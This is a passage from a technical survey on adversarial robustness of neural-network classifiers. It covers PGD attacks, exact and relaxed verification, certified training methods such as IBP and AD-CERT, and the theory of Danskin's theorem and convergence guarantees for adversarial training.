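The last column is calculated from the other three accuracies. At ε = 0.1, PGD overstates robust accuracy by less than one percentage point, but at ε = 0.4 the difference is almost ten points. These networks are tiny by current standards and only one was trained with PGD, so the figures do not carry over directly to larger adversarially trained models. But they show that a decent gradient attack can miss a large share of the attackable images.

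Tjeng and colleagues also found that the success rate of PGD fell sharply as the distance from the clean image to the nearest adversarial example approached ε. From a single random start, PGD finds an adversarial example only if the start lies in a region from which gradient steps lead to one. Such regions tend to fill much of the ball when the nearest adversarial example is close to the clean image, and tend to be smaller when it is near the edge of the ball. This suggests that training a network so that its adversarial examples lie just inside the edge of the ball could make it look robust without making it so.

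Exact verification takes much more computation as networks grow. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange extended the result to very simple networks in 2021 (both recounted in Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size. Known methods take exponential time in the worst case, because each ReLU unit whose sign is undetermined can double the number of linear pieces.

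The result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues verified two of their networks on the whole MNIST test set in about ten hours each on eight processors. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU units, their solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. The number of undetermined units matters more than the total. Two of their MNIST networks shared an architecture with 4,804 units. The one with certified training had an average of 121 undetermined units per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The one trained with PGD had 546 and took 136 seconds, and the solver left about 3% of its test images undecided.

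Verifiers have improved since then, but networks trained with PGD remain hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on PGD-trained networks with seven layers. They tested ten images for each of five combinations of dataset and ε, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and the verifier proved none of them robust. Ten images are a small sample, and a failed proof does not show that an adversarial example exists. For the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, AutoAttack left an accuracy of 41.99%, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy, but the verifier gave no useful lower bound.

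### High loss and misclassification

An attack that finds the global maximum of the cross-entropy loss can still miss an adversarial example. Suppose a three-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each at one point in the ε-ball. The network classifies this point correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.40, or 0.92. At another point, the probabilities are 0.45 for the correct class, 0.55 for one wrong class and zero for the third. The network misclassifies this point, but the loss is only 0.80. If no other point has a higher loss than the first, an exact solution of the inner maximisation returns the first point, and an evaluation that checks only that point wrongly counts the image as robust.

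A loss below ln 2 guarantees a correct classification. With K classes, a loss above ln K guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/K, so another class must have a higher one. Between these values, the classification can be right or wrong. This range is empty for two classes, runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and extends to 6.91 for a thousand classes.

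In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) use a similar example to criticise the standard objective. In principle, adversarial training is a zero-sum game in which the attacker tries to raise the number of errors and the defender tries to lower it. Because the number of errors changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, both sides use cross-entropy instead. Cross-entropy (divided by ln 2) is an upper bound on the error, so the defender limits the error by lowering cross-entropy, but the attacker can raise cross-entropy without raising the error.

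Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides different objectives. If zⱼ(x) is the score of class j at the input x, the attacker solves

max over j ≠ y and ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of [ zⱼ(x₀ + r) − z_y(x₀ + r) ],

and the defender minimises the average cross-entropy L(θ, x₀ + r\*, y) at the resulting perturbation r\*. The difference in brackets is positive exactly when class j beats the correct class. So if the maximum is positive, r\* produces an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists in the ball. In the example with three classes, the largest difference is ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 at the first point and ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 at the second. This attacker chooses the second point, which is the misclassified one.

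BETA, the attack built on this objective, runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong classes, so BETA computes about nine times as many gradients as PGD with the same number of steps.

BETA does well as a test of robustness. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps and a single start gave robust accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above those from the full AutoAttack. One component of AutoAttack also targets one wrong class at a time, using a rescaled difference between scores. Run alone with 30 steps, this component matched BETA on one model and gave a slightly lower accuracy on the other eight. The results support attacks that target individual classes, but they do not show that BETA is better than the existing targeted attack.

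Robey and colleagues also trained networks on BETA's perturbations and compared them with networks trained on ten-step PGD. They tested each network at its best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and at the end of training. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks they compared. These attacks all used gradients and did not include the full AutoAttack.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
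|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

The two ten-step methods perform similarly at the best checkpoint. They differ mainly in robust overfitting, a decline in robust test accuracy as training continues. It lowered the PGD network's accuracy by more than four points and hardly affected the BETA networks. Robey and colleagues attribute this difference to the attacker's better objective, but the comparison does not isolate that cause, because BETA also does far more search per image. The size of the effect is also uncertain. At the end of training, the PGD-trained network had 42.62% accuracy against AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, which is higher than its accuracy against ordinary PGD, even though the self-adjusting version is normally the stronger attack.

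Their claim that cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained network goes too far, because a maximum loss below ln 2 still rules out adversarial examples. The new objective offers a tighter bound. When an adversarial example exists, r\* is misclassified, so its loss is at least ln 2. The loss at r\* therefore also puts an upper bound on the number of attackable images, and it never exceeds the maximum loss in the ball.

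Both guarantees require an exact maximum, but the difference between two scores of a deep network also has many local maxima. For a ReLU network, this difference is piecewise linear, and Tjeng and colleagues showed how to determine exactly whether it can become positive.

### Lower and upper bounds

For larger networks, the maximum loss in the ε-ball usually has to be bracketed between two bounds:

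loss found by an attack ≤ maximum loss in the ε-ball ≤ loss computed from a relaxation.

A relaxation replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe. The worst output in the larger set is at least as bad as the worst real output. If it still gives the correct class the highest score, the image has a certificate of robustness, which an attack can never provide.

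Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest widely used relaxation. It begins with the range of values each pixel may take and computes a range for every unit, one layer at a time. In a linear layer with weights W and biases b, an interval with centre c and half-width s becomes one with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|s, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit sets any negative end of its interval to zero. At the output, IBP combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class.

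The intervals ignore how units depend on one another. Take a network with two classes, one input r between −1 and 1, and two hidden units, ReLU(r) and ReLU(−r). Let the margin, the score of the correct class minus that of the other, be

m = 1.5 − ReLU(r) − ReLU(−r).

The two units are never positive together, so the margin is 1.5 − |r|. It never falls below 0.5, so the network is robust. IBP can't prove this because it gives each unit the interval from 0 to 1 and allows both to be 1 at once, which yields a lowest margin of −0.5. With the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), the true maximum is 0.47 and the IBP bound is 0.97. An attack that stopped at r = 0.6 would give a loss of 0.34.

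*Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates do and do not offer for security, notes that convex relaxations typically give tighter bounds than IBP but apply to fewer kinds of networks. These relaxations are usually linear. One linear relaxation keeps the constraints of Tjeng and colleagues but lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, this limits the first unit to at most (1 + r)/2 and the second to at most (1 − r)/2. Their sum is therefore at most 1, so the lowest margin the relaxation allows is 0.5, which in this case is exact.

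Even the tighter relaxations can give weak guarantees on networks trained without them in mind. Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact distance from MNIST images to their nearest adversarial example for small networks of this kind and compared it with the distance that several relaxations could guarantee. Under the maximum norm, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance.

Images can also be hard to certify for reasons that have little to do with robustness. In one MNIST network with many weights close to zero, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25% in the second to zero. The share of images that the network misclassified outright or for which they found an adversarial example rose only from 14.36% to 15.03%. But the share they could not certify fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, because the solver ran out of time less often.

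### Certified training and its cost in accuracy

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so the network becomes both more robust and easier to certify. In the small example, suppose training reduces the weight of both hidden units from 1 to 0.7. The true lowest margin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the IBP bound rises from −0.5 to 0.1. The bound is still loose, but it is now positive, which proves the network is robust.

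Training on the IBP bound from the start tends to be unstable. Gowal and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2019, therefore began with the ordinary loss and moved gradually to the bound while increasing ε over hundreds of epochs. Surprisingly, training on tighter relaxations gives worse results than training on IBP. As a possible explanation, Melis and colleagues cite findings that tighter relaxations make the training objective less continuous and harder to minimise, and that training on IBP bounds makes those bounds tighter.

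The cost is that IBP training restricts the network more than robustness requires, because it also penalises combinations of unit values that can never occur. Most recent methods therefore mix the upper bound with the loss an attack finds. *MTL-IBP*, one of the methods in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), uses the weighted average

w · (IBP loss) + (1 − w) · (loss under attack), with w between 0 and 1.

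*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes a variant, Exp-IBP, that averages the logarithms of the two losses instead. SABR (Müller et al., 2023) uses PGD to choose a smaller box inside the ε-ball and computes interval bounds only for that box. TAPS (2023) uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

None of these mixed losses is a guaranteed upper bound. In the first version of the small network, the IBP loss is 0.97 and the attack loss is 0.34, so with w = 0.1 their weighted average is 0.40, below the true maximum of 0.47. This does not weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier computes them after training. The mixed loss only has to lead to a network that the verifier can handle.

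AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, changes the attack half of the mixture. It first trains a teacher network with PGD, then trains a student network of the same architecture to reproduce, on perturbed images, the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean ones. The IBP loss is the other half. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, Melis and colleagues varied the weight of the IBP loss between 0.0005 and 0.05. As the weight decreased, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose throughout, while certified accuracy, the share of images with a certificate, rose at first and then fell steeply.

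The next table compares the teachers with their students. It omits certified accuracy for the teachers because the verifier could not certify any of the ten images it tried for each teacher.

| Dataset and ε | Clean accuracy, teacher | Clean accuracy, student | AutoAttack, teacher | AutoAttack, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
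| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On MNIST, certification barely reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at the usual ε of 8/255, the student loses almost 20 percentage points of clean accuracy compared with the teacher, and about five points under AutoAttack. But the student's true robust accuracy on the test images is known to lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's is known only to be at most 41.99%. Both are far below the 75.28% of the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, though that figure has no comparable certificate.

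Certified accuracy at this ε has barely improved in years. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, a well-tuned version of plain IBP certifies 35.28% of the images, about half a point less than AD-CERT, but with clean accuracy five points lower. SortNet, which uses a special architecture instead of ReLU units, reaches 40.39%. *CTBENCH* (2024) retested many certified training methods under equal conditions and found that the advantage of newer methods shrank considerably once the older ones were properly tuned. Kaulen and colleagues compared four methods over a range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, all four, including plain IBP, achieved some of the best trade-offs, with modest differences between them. At 2/255, the newer methods were clearly ahead.

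Published figures may also be too favourable. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers commonly choose training settings based on test-set results. When Kaulen's team instead chose the settings on a separate fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, every method offered worse trade-offs on the test set. The certificates remain valid, since each is a proof about one image, but the share of new images that a network could certify is probably lower than the reported test-set share.

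## Whether training on a worst-case example lowers the robust loss

Suppose an attack found the exact worst perturbation of every training image. The parameter update would lower the loss at those perturbations, but other perturbations might then have a loss as high as the old maximum or higher. Researchers usually expect the maximum itself to fall because of Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result about the derivative of a maximum.

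### Danskin's theorem

For a single image, write L(θ, r) for the loss L(θ, x₀ + r, y), and φ(θ) for its highest value in the ε-ball:

φ(θ) = max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, r).

The robust loss is the average of φ over all images. Differentiating φ looks difficult because the worst perturbation changes with θ, so *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses Danskin's theorem.

A small example shows why the gradient of the robust loss can be computed with the worst perturbation held fixed, even though that perturbation depends on θ. Let L(θ, r) = θr − r²/2, with r between −1 and 1 and θ between 0 and 1. The worst perturbation is r = θ, so the robust loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2, and its slope is θ. Holding r fixed at the worst perturbation and differentiating L with respect to θ gives r, which also equals θ. The two slopes agree because L is flat in r at its peak, so the movement of r has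 no first-order effect on the loss. If the peak is at a corner of the ball and the loss is still rising outwards there, a small change in θ does not move the peak.

The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of perturbations, such as the ε-ball, and a loss whose gradient with respect to θ varies continuously with θ and r. Let M(θ) be the set of all perturbations that reach the maximum. If the parameters move in a direction d, φ changes at the rate

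φ′(θ; d) = max over r in M(θ) of ⟨d, ∇θL(θ, r)⟩.

As θ moves, the loss at each worst perturbation changes at its own rate, and φ changes at the highest of these rates. The perturbations in M(θ) all start with the same loss, so after a small move the one whose loss rose fastest, or fell slowest, gives the new maximum. Perturbations that start with a lower loss do not affect this rate, because a small enough move cannot raise their loss to the maximum.

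When M(θ) contains only one perturbation, φ is differentiable and its gradient is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states the theorem in this form for general maximisation problems, but notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately.

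### The corollary on descent directions

Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that would justify the usual parameter update even when several perturbations tie for the worst. It has three premises:

1. The loss is continuously differentiable in the parameters.
2. The perturbation r̄ reaches the global maximum of the loss in the ε-ball.
3. The gradient v = ∇θL(θ, r̄) is not zero.

The conclusion is that −v is a descent direction for φ, so a small enough step against v lowers the worst-case loss.

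Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate the first two premises. The gradient of a ReLU unit jumps at zero, but they argue that such points have measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one. PGD also finds local maxima rather than global ones. In their experiments, the loss on PGD examples still fell steadily during training. They took this as confirmation that the method works, although it shows only that the loss PGD found went down.

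The proof has a gap even if all three premises hold. It applies Danskin's theorem to the direction d = v. Since r̄ is one of the perturbations in M(θ),

φ′(θ; v) ≥ ⟨v, v⟩ = ‖v‖² > 0.

So φ rises along v, and Mądry and colleagues conclude that it falls along −v. For a differentiable function this would follow, because reversing the direction reverses the sign of the derivative. But a maximum of several functions can rise in both directions. For example, |θ| is the maximum of θ and −θ, and it rises on both sides of zero. The rate that matters for training is

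φ′(θ; −v) = max over r in M(θ) of −⟨v, ∇θL(θ, r)⟩,

which is negative only if v has a positive inner product with the gradient at every worst perturbation.

### A counterexample with two worst perturbations

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) identified the error and gave a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an optimal adversarial example increases the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

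Volkan Cevher, a co-author of that paper, gives a one-parameter example in his lecture slides. The loss is θr, where θ is the parameter and the perturbation r lies between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every r, so every r is a worst case. If the attack returns r = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a gradient descent step with learning rate η moves θ to −η. The attacker can then choose r = −1, which raises the loss to η. This refutes the corollary, but θ = 0 already minimises the robust loss, so no step could have lowered it.

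With two parameters, the update can fail even though a better one exists. Suppose an image has two worst perturbations, A and B, both with a loss of 1. The parameter gradient is (1, 1) at A and (−2, 1) at B. A step against A's gradient is a move in the direction (−1, −1), and the losses change at these rates:

- at A, (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) = −2;
- at B, (−1)(−2) + (−1)(1) = +1.

The worst-case loss therefore rises at a rate of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss at A falls to 0.8, but the loss at B rises to 1.1. With a learning rate of 0.001, the loss at B still rises, but by less. If the attack had returned B instead, the update would have lowered the loss at B and raised the loss at A, again at a rate of 1.

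Moving in the direction (0, −1) lowers both losses at a rate of 1. This direction is the negative of the shortest vector in the convex hull of the two gradients, which is the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Here the hull is the line segment from (1, 1) to (−2, 1). Its shortest vector is (0, 1), the average with a weight of 2/3 on A's gradient and 1/3 on B's.

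If the shortest vector u in the convex hull of the gradients at the worst perturbations is nonzero, a small step along −u lowers the loss at all of those perturbations. Every gradient w in the hull satisfies ⟨u, w⟩ ≥ ‖u‖², because otherwise moving slightly from u towards w would give a shorter vector. The loss at each worst perturbation therefore falls at an initial rate of at least ‖u‖² along −u, and no other direction of the same length guarantees a faster decrease. If u is zero, no direction lowers all the losses to first order.

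A plain average of the gradients is less reliable. Here it is (−0.5, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses. But if B's gradient were (−5, 1), the average would be (−2, 1), and a step against that would raise the loss at A. The shortest vector would still be (0, 1).

### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for the best combination of the gradients from several adversarial examples instead of using the gradient from one. This takes more computation, because the attack has to produce several good perturbations and each one requires its own parameter gradient.

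They report that DDi gives better directions than a PGD adversary. On CIFAR-10, training with DDi was more stable than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early on. These networks used smooth activation functions in place of ReLU and had no batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance across the batch. The theory does not cover batch normalisation, ReLU or momentum, which adds part of the previous updates to the current one. Cevher's slides describe an experiment that put them back.

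For networks with both ReLU and batch normalisation, Latorre and colleagues found that PGD training still performs better, and they say current theory cannot explain why. This is a serious limitation because both are standard in image classifiers. The result also suggests that robustness in those networks is limited by something other than how well the update follows the theoretical descent direction.

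Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), with Cevher again a co-author, raise another doubt about DDi in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the language model DeBERTa to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then attacked it with programs that replace words. DDi seemed to triple the model's robust accuracy. But the trained model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, so its probabilities hardly changed when the attacker tried a new word, and the search had little information for choosing replacements.

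Raina and colleagues therefore searched for adversarial examples against a calibrated copy of the model, in which they divided the output scores by a constant chosen on separate data to make its confidence match its accuracy. They then tested these examples on the original model. The table gives accuracies under two of the attacks, TextFooler and PWWS.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | TextFooler, calibrated | PWWS, calibrated |
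|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 20.42% | – | – |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.56% | 47.22% | 53.03% | 18.79% | 21.36% |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.59% | 58.02% | 64.45% | 17.73% | 25.20% |
| DDi | 87.90% | 56.54% | 61.07% | 18.36% | 23.08% |

Almost all of DDi's advantage disappears after calibration. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that normalises the gradient. Ordinary training with the same step produced a similar illusion of robustness, so the apparent gain did not come from the better descent direction. The CIFAR-10 results come from different networks and attacks and may have a different cause, but a comparison between DDi and PGD should still check for overconfidence.

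### Exact ties and near-ties

One reply to the counterexample is that exact ties almost never occur. Under the conditions of Danskin's theorem, φ is differentiable at almost every θ. At those θ, the loss must have the same parameter gradient at every worst perturbation, because otherwise φ′(θ; d) would not be linear in d. So at almost every θ, the gradient at any exact maximiser is the true gradient of φ, and the corollary holds.

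However, training tends to move the parameters towards points where several local maxima of the inner problem tie for the highest loss, because updates lower the highest maximum until another overtakes it. For example, |θ| is the maximum of θ and −θ, and its minimum is at the kink where the two are equal, even though the kink is a single point on the line.

Near-ties also matter, because training takes steps of finite size. Suppose the loss at A is 1.01 and the loss at B is 1.00, with the same gradients as before. A is now the only worst perturbation, so a step against its gradient is in a descent direction for the robust loss. But a step with learning rate η changes the loss at A to 1.01 − 2η and the loss at B to 1.00 + η. The maximum falls only if η is less than 0.01, and with η = 0.1 it rises to 1.10.

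Training can still make progress despite such an increase. The next table shows three steps of the example with η = 0.1, assuming that the gradients stay constant and the attack always finds the worst perturbation. The last column shows the result of using the shortest vector, (0, 1), at every step.

| Steps taken | Loss at A | Loss at B | Worst-case loss | Worst-case loss, shortest vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
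| 0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The usual update raises the worst-case loss at the first step, but both it and the shortest-vector update reach 0.71 after three steps. Under the usual update, the parameters zigzag as the attack switches from A to B and back, and the sideways movements cancel out. The shortest vector gives a smoother path but is no faster in this case.

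A similar result holds whenever φ is convex in the parameters. The gradient v at one worst perturbation is then a subgradient, meaning that the linear function with slope v through the current point never exceeds φ. If θ′ is any set of parameters with a lower worst-case loss, a step of size η gives

‖θ − ηv − θ′‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖² − 2η(φ(θ) − φ(θ′)) + η²‖v‖².

For small enough η, the step moves the parameters closer to θ′, even if it temporarily raises φ. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so this only suggests that the corollary's failure may be harmless in practice. In any case, each training step uses a small random batch, so it can raise the average loss over the whole dataset even when no image has tied perturbations.

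It is unclear how often gradients conflict in real networks. Cevher's slides show that attacks from different starting points end at distinct perturbations with similar losses, as Mądry and colleagues found in their restart experiment. But two perturbations can be far apart and still have nearly the same parameter gradient. The corollary fails only if the inner product of the gradients is zero or negative, which cannot be determined from the distance between perturbations.

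### Exact best responses can cycle

Zigzagging can also go on indefinitely if the attacker and learner each respond fully to the other. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treat adversarial training as a zero-sum game in which the two take turns. The attacker finds the best perturbations against the current classifier, and the learner then finds the best classifier for those perturbations. They prove that this process may not converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model with robust and non-robust features.

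The loss θr from Cevher's example shows how such a cycle can arise. Let both θ and r lie between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the attacker chooses r = 1, and the learner's best response is θ = −1. The attacker then chooses r = −1, and the learner returns to θ = 1. Both sides solve their own problem exactly every time, but the worst-case loss stays at 1, whereas it would be zero at θ = 0.

The point θ = 0, r = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Balcan and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one such equilibrium in which neither side randomises, and that its classifier is robust. Alternating best responses may still never reach it.

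In ordinary adversarial training, unlike in this game, the learner takes one small step before the attacker responds. In the example, if the learner starts at θ = 0.05 and takes gradient steps of size 0.1, θ alternates between −0.05 and 0.05. It still does not converge, but the worst-case loss stays at 0.05, and a lower learning rate would bring that loss closer to zero. Balcan and colleagues' theorem is therefore most relevant when the learner fits the perturbed data closely before the attack runs again. They also report experiments in which adversarial training did not converge.

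*AT-Field* (2026) offers a proof that training samples in different batches can form a game without a potential, which is a single function that every player's improving moves would lower. These interactions can make gradient descent cycle, so the training loss itself may not converge.

### When the attack finds only a local maximum

Mądry and colleagues also tried to extend the corollary to local maxima. Given a local maximum r̂, they restrict the ε-ball to a smaller set S′, where r̂ has the highest loss. Applying the corollary to S′ shows that a step against the gradient at r̂ lowers the worst loss within S′. If r̂ is an isolated peak, S′ can be small enough to exclude all ties, so Latorre and colleagues' objection does not apply.

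The argument is correct in that case, but it applies only to an attacker confined to S′. Suppose that in the near-tie example the attack returned A at every step because it could not find B. After three steps, the loss would be 0.41 at A and 1.30 at B. Training would appear to have more than halved the worst-case loss, when it had actually raised it by more than a quarter. An exact attack would have switched to B after the first step, and training on B would have reversed the increase.

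An inexact solution can also stop training altogether. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, give an example with a single ReLU unit and the loss

L(θ, r) = max(θr, 0)², with r between −1 and 1.

At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is r = 1, where the loss is 1 and its derivative with respect to θ is 2. A gradient step would therefore reduce θ and the worst-case loss. But r = 0 is also a stationary point. Both the loss and its derivative with respect to θ are zero there, so an attack that returned r = 0 would leave θ unchanged. FOSC is also zero at r = 0, so checking it would not reveal that the attack had failed.

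The same happens at every negative r, where the ReLU unit outputs zero. PGD with a uniformly random start would begin in this flat region half the time and stay there. Otherwise, it would climb to r = 1 and produce the correct gradient, so training would still make progress on average, but more slowly.

Liang and colleagues argue that practitioners often stop the inner search too early. They ran the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The number of iterations needed to reach the highest loss varied between images, and the default limit usually ended the search too soon. Attacks used in training usually run for far fewer iterations than that limit. Liang and colleagues' solver stops when an estimate of stationarity falls below a tolerance, which helps with unfinished searches but would accept r = 0 in the ReLU example.

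An update can lower the worst-case loss even if the inner maximisation is not solved exactly. In the first example, with L(θ, r) = θr − r²/2, the slope of φ at θ = 0.6 is 0.6. An attack that stopped halfway, at r = 0.3, would give a slope of 0.3, so the update would be half as large but would still lower the worst-case loss. More generally, if φ has a gradient v and the attack gives a gradient v̂, a small step against v̂ lowers φ whenever ⟨v̂, v⟩ is positive.

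A small optimality gap does not guarantee that training on the perturbation found will lower the robust loss. In the near-tie example, the loss at B is only 0.01 below the maximum at A, but the inner product of their parameter gradients is −1, so even a small gradient step on B raises the worst-case loss. A guarantee for approximate attacks must ensure that a perturbation with nearly the highest loss also has nearly the same parameter gradient as the worst perturbation. If the loss is strongly concave in r, the worst perturbation is unique and every perturbation with almost the same loss is close to it. If the parameter gradient also varies smoothly with r, these perturbations have nearly the same gradient.

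## A convergence guarantee for approximate attacks

Wang and colleagues prove that if the attack brings FOSC below a tolerance δ for every training image, training approaches a stationary point of the robust loss, up to an error that depends on δ. Jiaojiao Fan found a bug in the original proof, and Wang and colleagues published a corrected version in December 2021.

### Assumptions and statement

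The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth. All distances are Euclidean, and three constants limit how fast the gradients change:

- If the parameters move by a distance s, the parameter gradient changes by at most L_θθ·s.
- If the input moves by s, the parameter gradient changes by at most L_θx·s.
- If the parameters move by s, the input gradient changes by at most L_xθ·s.

L_θx matters most for approximate attacks, because it limits how much an imperfect adversarial example can distort the parameter update.

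The theorem also assumes that the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input, with μ > 0. For any two points x₁ and x₂ in the ε-ball,

L(x₁) ≤ L(x₂) + ⟨∇ₓL(x₂), x₁ − x₂⟩ − (μ/2)‖x₁ − x₂‖².

Without the last term, this is ordinary concavity. The last term makes the loss fall below each tangent plane at least as fast as a parabola with curvature μ. A strongly concave loss has only one maximiser in the ball, because if there were two, the loss halfway between them would be higher. This rules out the ties between maximisers used in the counterexample to Mądry and colleagues' corollary, so the parameter gradient at the worst perturbation is the gradient of the robust loss.

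Finally, the theorem assumes a limit on the noise from random batches. With an exact attack, the squared distance between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on the whole training set must average at most σ².

Let ρ be the robust loss averaged over the training images, and let Δ be its value at the start of training minus its lowest possible value. Under these assumptions, the gradient of ρ changes by at most L_ρ times the distance the parameters move, where

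L_ρ = L_θθ + L_θxL_xθ/μ.

With T parameter updates, a learning rate of η = √(Δ/(T·L_ρ·σ²)) and T ≥ ΔL_ρ/σ², the theorem states that

(1/T) Σₜ E‖∇ρ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(L_ρΔ/T) + 2L_θx²δ/μ.

The left-hand side is the expected squared gradient norm, averaged over all training steps. More updates reduce the first term on the right, but only a better attack reduces the second.

### From FOSC to the parameter gradient

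Let x̂ be the point the attack returns for one image and x\* the worst allowed input. Writing down the strong concavity inequality once with the tangent plane at x̂ and once with the tangent plane at x\*, and adding the two, gives

μ‖x\* − x̂‖² ≤ ⟨∇ₓL(x̂), x\* − x̂⟩ + ⟨∇ₓL(x\*), x̂ − x\*⟩.

The first product is at most FOSC(x̂), by the definition of FOSC. The second is zero or negative, because the loss cannot rise in any allowed direction from its maximum. Therefore

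‖x\* − x̂‖ ≤ √(δ/μ).

(At this point, two lines of the printed proof have the gradient with respect to θ where the argument needs the gradient with respect to x.)

By the smoothness assumption, the parameter gradient at x̂ differs from the one at x\* by at most L_θx√(δ/μ). The same bound holds for the gradient averaged over a batch.

The earlier example L(θ, r) = θr − r²/2, with r between −1 and 1, satisfies these conditions with μ = 1 and L_θx = 1. If θ = 0.6 and an attack stops at r = 0.3, the slope in r is 0.3 and r can still increase by 0.7, so FOSC is their product, 0.21. By the theorem, the distance to the worst perturbation is at most √0.21, or about 0.46. The true distance and the error in the parameter gradient are both 0.3.

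The bound also shows that a small FOSC implies a small distance only when FOSC is small relative to the curvature of the loss. Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies both δ and μ by that constant, so √(δ/μ) stays the same.

The rest of the proof follows a single parameter update. Its expected effect on the robust loss is at most

−(η/2)‖∇ρ‖² + ηL_θx²δ/μ + L_ρη²σ².

The three terms are the progress along the true gradient, the possible damage from the inexact attack, and the possible damage from batch noise. The robust loss can fall by at most Δ over the whole run. Summing over the T updates, dividing by ηT/2 and substituting the learning rate gives the theorem.

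### What the bound guarantees

With L_θx = 1, δ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the second term of the theorem is 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.2. The bound on the average squared gradient norm therefore stays above 0.2 however long training lasts. If the other two smoothness constants are also 1, L_ρ is 11. With σ = 1 and Δ = 2, the first term takes 8,800 updates to fall to 0.2 and 880,000 to fall to 0.02.

Here, each adversarial example is within √0.1, or about 0.32, of the worst input, and the error in the parameter gradient is also at most 0.32. If the true gradient of the robust loss is longer than 0.32, its inner product with the approximate gradient is positive, so a small enough step lowers the robust loss. Closer to a stationary point, the error can be larger than the gradient, and the update may raise the robust loss.

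The theorem assumes that FOSC is at most δ for every example, but the proof needs only a bound on the average. The squared error of a batch gradient is at most L_θx²/μ times the average FOSC in the batch, so a few poorly converged examples add little to the bound. FOSC can also be averaged over the updates. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the tolerance falls linearly from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 epochs, so it averages about 0.21. We can use this average as δ, provided the attack reaches the tolerance before it runs out of steps. With L_θx = 1 and μ = 0.1 as before, the floor would be 4.2.

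Wang and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can find a robust model if δ is small enough. This doesn't follow, because a stationary point can have a high loss. For example, the loss

L(θ, r) = 2 + cos θ − r²/2

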